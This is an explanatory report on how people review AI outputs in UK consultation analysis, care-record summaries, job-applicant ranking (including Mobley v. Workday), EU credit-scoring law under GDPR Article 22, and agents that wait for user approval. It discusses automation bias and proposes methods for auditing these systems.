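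### Time saved and what officials still checked

In the Scottish evaluation, officials checked the theme list and then every sorted answer. The median check took 23 seconds. Reviewers said that Consult saved them a lot of time, but Makinson and colleagues report no timed manual analysis for comparison. Approving the themes was slow and tiring, partly because reviewers couldn't change the list afterwards and felt it had to be perfect. But their changes made the list more useful for policy. For example, they split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each.

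The clearest figures on time come from a review of the water industry. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a UK government press release from October 2025, reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then needed 22 hours to check the results. The checking averaged about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can hardly have read them all, though the team did read the responses from stakeholders in detail. The government also projects that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year across all its consultations.

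In May 2025 the UK government said that officials would always review the themes and how Consult had sorted responses into them. That review need not cover every answer. The Scottish reviewers wanted to check only some answers in future, though they did not yet trust the sorting unchecked. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which covers a similar tool, makes a formal check of the sorting optional. The department prefers to spend staff time on the theme list, because a theme missing from the list can't be assigned to any answer.

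### Agreement when reviewers see the AI's answer first

A much larger evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), seems to show that Consult is more consistent than people. In it, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation about disability benefits. Single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, and Consult's F1 score against them was 0.816. When two people reviewed the same answer, they chose identical themes only 65% of the time, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. The team concludes that Consult sorts answers at least as well as a human process.

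The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because every reviewer started from Consult's themes. Suppose two reviewers check Consult's themes for the same 100 answers and each corrects 20, with no overlap. Each agrees with Consult on 80 answers, but they agree with each other on only 60. Consult looks more reliable than either reviewer only because both started from its output. The two scores also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between those phases.

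Such scores can be unstable, as they were for answers sent through a campaign website. When two reviewers checked each answer, Consult scored about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored about 0.86. The reviewers or the theme list may account for as much of that increase as the tool does, although the Incubator for AI treats it as a marked improvement by the tool.

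The water review's headline comparison has a different flaw. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. The F1 scores in the notes to the UK government's press release are a fairer comparison, and Consult's lead there is much smaller. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

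The Department for Transport tested its tool in two ways. The tool scored 0.75 when people had sorted the answers without seeing its output, and 0.93 when researchers started from its output and corrected it. The two tests used different questions, so reviewers' deference to the AI may not explain the whole gap, but the department names such deference as a risk of the second design. Buyers of such a tool should ask for its score from a test in which reviewers worked without seeing the AI's output.

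### Tests for summaries and sorting

A reader can check a summary quickly if each statement links to the passage behind it. In the hospital case, "health complications" would link to the note that names delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. Consult's reviewers similarly needed example answers when they approved themes. They first saw three for each theme, which they found too few, and later saw ten.

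A fact left out of a summary has no link to click, so omission needs its own test. Rickman checked for invention by searching the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record. Across about 1.6 million opportunities, the four models invented a term 18 times. A council that tested only for invention would have approved Gemma, whose main fault was leaving things out. To test for omission, social workers could read 100 records before seeing any summaries, list the facts in each that affect care, and count how many the summaries miss. Omitting a fall should count for more than omitting a hobby.

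A swapped-attribute test, like the change of gender in the care study, then shows whether the omissions affect one group more than another. Language models can summarise the same record differently each time, so the tester should also run the unchanged record several times and check whether the gap between genders is larger than this ordinary variation. The tester should check the measuring tool too. Rickman dropped one program for scoring the tone of a text because it gave different scores to original records that differed only in gender. Swapping doesn't suit records in which gender matters, such as those about domestic violence, so people have to review the summaries of those records directly.

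Some attributes are hard to swap because they affect everything a person writes. For these, an organisation can compare real groups, as the Incubator for AI did for disability. Reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from people who did not. The similar rates are reassuring, but the comparison is weaker evidence than a swap because the two groups wrote different answers and the reviewers had again seen Consult's themes first.

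Staff also need to check the sorted items that would otherwise go unread. In the Scottish consultation, Consult put 1,086 answers under "No reason given", while the reviewers put 723 there. An official who read only the answers under the main themes would miss any good argument in that category. Staff should regularly read a random sample from the bottom of any sorted list, especially when an AI ranks people, such as job applicants.

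The rarer the problem staff want to find, the larger the random sample they need to read. If 2% of answers raise a concern that the tool missed, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one answer in 1,000 does, the chance is 14%. The Department for Transport uses a similar estimate to decide how many responses its reviewers should read before they approve the main themes. Its tool also searches separately for rare points that could matter to policy.

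Anyone who finds a mistake needs a way to correct the record. For example, a social worker who notices that a summary omits a fall should be able to add it, find out who else has used that summary, and make sure that later summaries include the fall. If she corrects only her own copy, the omission may return the next time a colleague asks for a summary.

### Why a summary is hard to appeal

Suppose a manager reads in an AI summary of a woman's care notes that she is independent, and offers her six hours of care a week. A fuller summary would have led to ten. The council's letter gives the number of hours and may list her needs, but it doesn't mention the summary, because the manager formally made the decision. She can appeal against the six hours, but she probably doesn't know that an AI summarised her notes.

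Even if she obtained the summary, she might find every sentence in it true. The fault is that the model would have summarised the same notes differently for a man, and she can't see that version. Only someone with access to the model and many records can discover the pattern. She would struggle to meet even Huang and Grote's triggering standard, the lower bar for starting a review.

People who answer a consultation have even less to appeal against. If Consult files someone's objection under "No reason given", they receive no personal decision, and the only effect may be a policy made without considering their point. The law also tends to focus on later steps. For example, the EU's AI Act exempts some purely preparatory systems from its high-risk rules.

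The organisation therefore has to look for these faults itself, without waiting for complaints. A council can also make appeals more useful by telling people that an AI summarised their notes and offering them copies of the notes and the summary. When the woman appeals against her six hours, the reviewer should read the original notes before the summary. Otherwise the same omission may well lead to the same decision.

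## Job applicants ranked by AI

Software that screens job applications usually recommends, because a person decides whom to interview and makes every offer. But if a recruiter doesn't have time to read every application, the ranking also determines which applicants a person considers at all.

### From application to shortlist

The software first parses each application, extracting details such as past jobs, qualifications and skills. It then scores each applicant against the job advertisement and sorts the applicants by score. The employer sets a cut-off, which may be a minimum score or the number of applications a recruiter has time to open, and the recruiter works down the list from the top.

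Workday, a US software company, makes one such scoring tool, called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the advertisement and from the application, compares them, and gives the employer one of six results: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the description of these steps that Workday gave in the lawsuit. An applicant whose CV the software can't read might get no score, even if she fits the job well.

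Other systems compare whole texts. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, simulated one with three language models. Each model converted the job advertisement and every CV into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An applicant's score was the cosine similarity between the CV's embedding and the advertisement's, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The researchers ranked the CVs by this score and kept the top 10%. Equal treatment would have given half of these places to CVs with names and club memberships that suggested a white man, but those CVs took between 61% and 84%, depending on the job and the group they competed with.

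A CV's score can also depend on who or what wrote it. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models tend to choose CVs they generated themselves over those written by people or other models, even when the content is equally good. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs.

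### 1,000 applicants, 50 read

Suppose an employer advertises one job and receives 1,000 applications. The software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50, interviews ten people and hires one. The recruiter chooses freely among those 50, so the AI only recommends in their cases, but in effect it decides the other 950, because the ranking alone eliminates those applicants.

Suppose also that 100 of the applicants would do the job well. A random pick of 50 files would include about five of them, while the software's top 50 includes 30. The employer has 30 good people to choose from and may be very pleased with the software. But the recruiter never opens the other 70 applications, so even perfect judgement on her part can't help those applicants.

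A strict cut-off also magnifies small biases. In a hypothetical pool of 500 men and 500 women who are equally good, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, so about two-thirds of applicants score within ten points of the average. A fair ranking would put about 25 men and 25 women in the top 50. If the software takes three points off every woman's score for a reason unrelated to the job, the top 50 will contain about 33 men and 17 women. A recruiter who read the top 500 instead would see about 280 men and 220 women.

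US lawyers often judge such gaps by the four-fifths rule, which requires a protected group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls it the country's dominant legal test for adverse impact. With the same three-point penalty, the women's rate is 79% of the men's rate if the recruiter reads 500 files, but a little over half the men's rate if she reads 50.

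Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, 2025). How much this protects the 950 depends on what those organisations count as review, since a recruiter can take part in every rejection by selecting all 950 files and clicking "reject" without opening any of them.

### Choosing with advice from a biased AI

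A person does judge the top 50 applicants, but the AI can influence that judgement too. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each trial, a participant saw five CVs and had four minutes to pick three candidates. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and these four men were equally qualified. The fifth man was unqualified, and including him helped to hide the study's purpose and exposed inattentive participants. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

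Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group, and the severely biased AI recommended candidates from only one group. The moderately biased AI used the rates at which the three language models had preferred white candidates, or the same rates reversed.

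The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the white candidates. The high-status jobs paid over $110,000 a year on average and the low-status jobs about $30,000 to $35,000.

| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
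| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured its preferred group at rates that did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the bias was severe, they followed the AI slightly less closely, but still favoured that group 85% to 91% of the time.

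Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. Some said its recommendations were unimportant to their decisions. These people's choices moved by 4 percentage points on average when the AI was severely biased toward common stereotypes, such as by recommending only white men for high-status jobs, but by 49 points when it was severely biased in the opposite direction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it.

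The experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. Using its advice to break a tie was reasonable in each trial, and the discrimination shows only in the totals. The results don't show how often people would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. The participants were also paid online volunteers rather than a sample of recruiters, although hiring experience made no significant difference to their choices.

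Taking an implicit association test before making their choices seemed to reduce participants' bias, but the evidence is weak. The test measures how quickly a person links, say, white faces with high-status words. The University of Washington reports that bias fell by 13% among participants who took it first. The order of the tasks did affect choices differently for high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the follow-up comparisons between particular groups was significant. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices either. The test may have made participants think about stereotypes, but not necessarily check the AI's advice.

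### Whether a person and an AI do better together

An employer could accept a recruiter deferring somewhat to the AI if the two together still chose better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content, such as writing, showed gains.

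The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make it worse when the AI was more accurate. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them was weaker than today's.

In hiring, a recruiter's review is therefore most valuable where she knows more than the software, for instance about what a particular team needs. Employers seldom know whether the recruiter or the software is more accurate, because they never see how the people they rejected would have done in the job. A recruiter and software that together pick good employees on average can still discriminate, as the example with 33 men and 17 women shows.

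### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. He says some rejections came within hours (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The case now has three other plaintiffs and also includes claims of sex discrimination.

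The claims rest mainly on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify a practice, and prove that the practice caused the disparity.

Workday denies discriminating. It says that its technology considers only qualifications, that customers choose whether and how to use the tools, and that employers decide whom to reject. In a November 2026 court filing, it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

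According to the law firm Proskauer, the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. He amended it, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on a different theory, that Workday acts as the employers' agent. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview to Workday's tools. If so, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

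In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join the age claim. Workday had argued that nobody belonged in such a group because the company "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants. Lin replied that this contradicted Workday's account of Candidate Skills Match. She added that software can take part in a decision even if it can't reject anyone automatically. The same reasoning would apply to a tool that only ranks 1,000 applicants.

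These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and a Workday spokesperson told KEYT that the order relied on "allegations, not evidence".

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed but dismissed a race claim that one plaintiff had added without permission, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, which Workday says would include millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse that request and to break up the existing age group. She has set a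 hearing for 9 March 2027.

In its November filings, Workday also disputes the evidence. It says that nothing shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

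If that last point is accurate, a long run of rejections is poor evidence either way about whether the software is biased. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, 999 are rejected whether or not the ranking is fair, and a biased ranking changes only who reaches the top 50. To detect that bias, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants advance, with and without the tool.

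Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot on its own website. Mobley's case concerns whether the maker of a tool is liable alongside the employers who use it. Experts cited in a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* say few applicants have sued over such tools, perhaps because many don't know that employers use them. An applicant ranked 600th usually gets a standard rejection email, which gives her nothing specific to appeal.

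### Judging before seeing the score

An employer can hide the AI's score until the recruiter has recorded her own view of the applicant. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people on a nutrition task. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so recruiters may resent such a rule or look for ways around it.

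This remedy therefore has direct experimental support, though not from hiring. The recruiter has to judge each applicant before she sees that applicant's score. Every participant in Wilson and colleagues' experiment began with a trial without AI, but this didn't stop them from following the AI afterwards.

Hiding the scores does little if the recruiter knows that she is reading the top 50, because being on the list is itself a recommendation. The employer can avoid this by shuffling the files and mixing in some lower-ranked ones without marking them.

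### Reading low-ranked files

Reading those extra files also reveals good applicants the ranking missed. In the example, 70 of the 950 unread applicants would do the job well, so a random sample of 50 would contain about four of them. Wilson and colleagues chose a pace of roughly a minute per CV to match real screening. At a minute each, the sample takes 50 minutes to read, and all 950 would take almost 16 hours.

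The case for random reading is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment. A single small sample is also imprecise. If four of the 50 are good, the number of good applicants among the 950 could plausibly be from about 20 to 180. An employer should therefore combine samples from many vacancies before judging the software. It should also invite the good applicants it finds to interview, because otherwise the exercise won't help them.

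Barach proposes finding people whom the software has treated unfairly by running a swapped-attribute test on each application, which is more efficient than random reading. The test replaces details linked to a protected characteristic with those of the favoured group, and flags the application if the outcome changes. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant who scored 68 would be flagged if her score rose to 74 after the replacement. In Barach's evaluation, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people harmed, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%.

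The test used public data on incomes and criminal reoffending, not job applications. It counted people as harmed only if the replacement changed their outcome, so the method was tested against its own definition of harm. The method misses any bias that works through details nobody thought to replace. An employer could use it to choose some files for re-reading, but should still pick others at random.

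### Written reasons and disagreement rates

Requiring recruiters to record reasons has some indirect support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people in a simulated flying task made fewer automation bias errors when they had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. But being held accountable differs somewhat from filling in a box. A recruiter who writes "lacks experience" after seeing a low score may just be justifying the score. She may also leave out what influenced her without realizing it, like the participants who called the AI's advice unimportant.

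Reasons are more useful if the reviewer writes them before she sees the score and ties them to a requirement in the advertisement. An applicant can challenge "No payroll experience", for example, by pointing to a job on their CV. Nobody can write such a reason for the 950 applicants whose files no one opens, so an employer that promises reasons to everyone has to read more files or admit that the software made the decision.

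Tracking how often recruiters disagree with the AI takes little effort, but the figure is easy to misread. A disagreement rate of 2% could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody checks it. Tracking is mainly useful for measurement, and none of the experiments above tested whether it changes recruiters' behaviour.

Recording a recruiter's view before she sees the AI's score can help reveal correct judgements she later gave up, which the final disagreement rate alone doesn't show. Suppose she reads 200 files and initially disagrees with the AI about 40 of them. After seeing the scores, she changes her mind on 36, which leaves a final disagreement rate of 2%. A second recruiter, who doesn't see the scores, then examines the 40 disputed files and finds that the AI was right about only 20. The first recruiter was right about the other 20 but kept only four of her original 40 views, so she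 gave up at least 16 correct judgements.

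## When a credit score counts as the decision

A bank employee looking at a credit score is in much the same position as a recruiter looking at a ranked list. In lending, though, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan, so a refused applicant may find that neither can or will explain the refusal. After a German case raised this problem, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a score can itself be the decision.

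### One refused loan and two companies

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells businesses information about how likely people are to pay what they owe. To score a person, it assigns her to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't provide the missing details either, because a business that buys a score generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

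OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. SCHUFA objected that the questions no longer mattered, partly because it had already erased the score. The Court of Justice answered them anyway in December 2023.

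### What Article 22 forbids and allows

The law in question was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

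There are three exceptions. A company may decide automatically if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

Safeguards are required even when an exception applies. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision. The court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights and also require companies to minimise errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

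Suppose an online lender automatically refuses an applicant because of an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. The right to human intervention entitles her to have an employee look at the case. The right to express her view lets her explain the mix-up, and the right to contest the decision lets her ask for a different outcome. If she couldn't explain, the employee might check the same wrong record and refuse her again.

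### How the court found a decision in the score

Article 22 applied to SCHUFA only if the score was a decision, if automated processing alone produced it, and if it affected OQ significantly. The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The Court of Justice read the word broadly, partly because the preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that a decision could include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the score's effect, the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer applying for it has a low score.

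It therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and another company "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

When the score counts as the decision, an employee's signature on the bank's refusal does not stop the decision from being solely automated, because no person examined the case at the agency. If the refusal were the only decision, the bank could argue that her signature meant the process was not solely automated. But when the score is the decision, her involvement makes a difference only if it leads the bank to rely less on the score.

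The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to meet the conditions in Article 22, and OQ could not demand an explanation of an automated decision from it. At most, she could demand one from the bank, which generally wouldn't have the information. This is the most convincing part of the reasoning, although it may sound odd to call a number a decision.

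The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal. The Wiesbaden court had to determine whether German law authorised it, and seriously doubted that it did. The relevant provision, Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies create them. If the provision was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would be breaking the prohibition.

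This was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Its reasoning may extend beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions, as DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports. Workday's defence is that employers decide whom to reject, which resembles what SCHUFA said about lenders. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications, the ranking arguably plays as large a part in the outcome for the other 950 applicants as the score did for OQ. But the court has not ruled on such a case, and in OQ's case it had a specific finding about what banks do with low scores.

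### The explanation a refused customer is owed

An explanation is of little use if it describes a different result from the one that led to a refusal. This seems to have happened in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The agency later told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

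In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The agency gave CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had met its duty to explain. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the agency should disclose the data it had used about CK, its formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

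The Court of Justice held instead that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it sent CK, it also had to explain how it reached the real one.

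The court based this on the purpose of the explanation, since people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency might write to CK: "Your score was 480 and the operator requires 500. We used your age, your address and two late payments in 2023. Without the late payments, your score would have been 530." CK can then check whether she paid late. If the bills belonged to a previous tenant, she has evidence that the decision used wrong data.

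A letter that said only "your score would have been higher at another address" would help CK much less. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and changes her circumstances to get a different one, for example by paying off a debt. The letter about the address helps mainly with recourse. To contest the refusal, CK also needs to see her data. The GDPR gives her a separate right to see it, so a company would do well to send the data with the letter.

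A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can't simply withhold it. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. CK may therefore never see the formula, but a judge can check whether the explanation she received matches it.

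This compromise is sensible but slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment on what the agency had to tell her. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, so in practice much depends on what companies explain without being sued.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. It presented the package to member states in November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

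The dispute is mainly about the exception for contracts. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that the proposal would weaken the requirement that an automated decision be necessary (cited in Vorniceanu, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). If necessity depended on how a company had designed its service, automation could become lawful just because the business model relied on it. For instance, a lender that promised an answer within 60 seconds could argue that it had no time to involve a person.

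EU governments appear to have dropped this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Summaries in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describe several changes to the GDPR but mention none to Article 22.

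MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft in June that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. The full Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and negotiations with the Council can't start until it does, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 applies until the two agree on a text and it takes effect.

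Even if Article 22 survives intact, refused borrowers could find it harder to get an explanation, because CK obtained hers through the separate right of access to one's own data, which the Council's text could narrow. According to Lewis Silkin, that text would let a company treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests only to cause harm.

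The Commission's version worries trade union researchers more. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study by Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute, which applied the proposed changes to four past cases. In one, Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose data and information about some of its automated decisions. The researchers argue that under the new rules a company could resist such requests by saying the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. A lender might try the same argument against a borrower preparing to contest a refusal.

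### When 98 of 100 refusals follow the score

Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants in a month, and 98 of them had scores below its cut-off. This doesn't establish that the score decides, because the figure leaves out the people with low scores who got a loan. The table compares two invented lenders.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers refused | 98 | 98 |
| Low scorers approved | 2 | 147 |
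| High scorers refused | 2 | 2 |
| Share of refusals that had a low score | 98% | 98% |
| Share of low scorers refused | 98% | 40% |

At both lenders, 98 of 100 refusals go to applicants with low scores. But Lender A refuses almost all low scorers, which matches the pattern the Wiesbaden court found, while Lender B approves most of them. The useful figure is therefore the share of low scorers the lender refuses.

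Even Lender A might claim that its staff decide. A low score often reflects facts that a careful employee would count against an applicant without seeing the score, such as unpaid debts, so she could agree with the score 98 times without following it. The lender can test this by having other employees decide the 98 refused applications again with the score hidden. If they refuse 90, most of the refusals have grounds other than the score. If they refuse only 35, the score probably caused most of the refusals.

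One group of employees should decide 98 loan applications without seeing the credit score, and another group should decide the same applications with the score visible. Both groups are needed because employees disagree with one another even when they see the same information. If the group with the score refuses 93 applications and the group without it refuses 35, the score accounts for about 58 refusals. The test also shows whether the files contain anything else to decide on. To reach a view without the score, an employee needs more than a name and a loan amount, such as payslips, bank statements and the applicant's own explanation.

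Lender A should also look at the reasons for its two approvals. If an employee approved one applicant because he had already paid off the debt behind his low score, staff can evidently depart from the score for a good reason. If both approvals were mistakes, they wouldn't be evidence that staff can do this.

A good result would strengthen Lender A's case but not settle it. The phrase "draws strongly" suggests that the score has to influence the outcome, which favours a lender whose staff would have refused the same people without the score. But the Court of Justice relied on how often low scores led to refusals, and it did not consider a lender of this kind.

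A lender like A can be cautious by treating the score as the decision. It would then tell refused applicants their score and the main data behind it, correct any errors, and ask an employee who can approve the loan to reconsider the case. Its contract with the credit agency should specify who explains the score, since applicants will complain to the lender but the agency has the information.

A lender that automates only its approvals would still fall under Article 22. An automatic approval creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so on the article's wording the lender needs an exception for approvals too. If a person signs every refusal but almost never departs from the score, the score still counts as the decision for those refusals.

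### How much reliance is too much

A fair objection to this test is that it is vague, because the Court of Justice never defined "strongly". The Court also wrote that the score plays a "determining role" and that a low one leads to refusal in almost all cases. These descriptions fit a lender that refuses 98% of low scorers, but it is unclear whether they fit one that refuses 70%. Lender B, at 40%, is probably safe, but nobody can say where between 40% and 98% the line falls.

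A fixed percentage would be clearer but easy to evade. If the limit were 95%, Lender A could fall below it by approving six of every 100 low scorers at random, without anyone properly considering an application. A rule that only the final refusal counts would also be clear, but it would have left OQ without an explanation. Courts often apply standards without numerical limits. The tribunal in the Air Canada case, for instance, had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care with its chatbot.

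These replies help the lender more than they help the credit agency. The agency calculates the score before the lender acts, and it may sell the same score to Lender A and Lender B. Under the court's wording, the score could be a decision when A uses it but not when B does, and the agency can't see how either lender's staff work. The agency could require lenders to report what share of low scorers they refuse, or it could treat every score as a decision.

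Treating every score as a decision would settle the question of safeguards, and explaining scores and correcting wrong data are worthwhile in any case. But Article 22 also requires the agency to qualify for an exception. A credit agency often has no contract with the people it scores and may not have their explicit consent, so it may need a law that authorises the scoring. The doubts about Paragraph 31 could therefore matter more to SCHUFA than the exact meaning of "strongly".

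## AI agents that prepare actions for approval

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. Many agents prepare actions for their user to approve. Unlike a recruiter or a bank employee, this user asked for the action herself, so she usually wants to approve it.

### From request to approval

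Suppose a landlord tells an agent to pay her plumber. The agent searches her email for the invoice, copies the amount and account number, opens her bank's payment page and fills in the form. Then it stops and shows her a request to pay $480 to Harris Plumbing from her current account. It submits the form only if she approves.

A user asked to approve a payment sees only the agent's final request. If the agent picked up an invoice she has already paid, the request looks the same as a correct one. To catch the mistake, she has to remember the earlier payment or open the invoice herself.

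Coding agents work the same way. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent reads the files, drafts new lines, shows them beside the old ones and waits for approval. But one bug may require edits to six files and a dozen commands, and few programmers want to approve each of them, so products let users choose which actions need approval.

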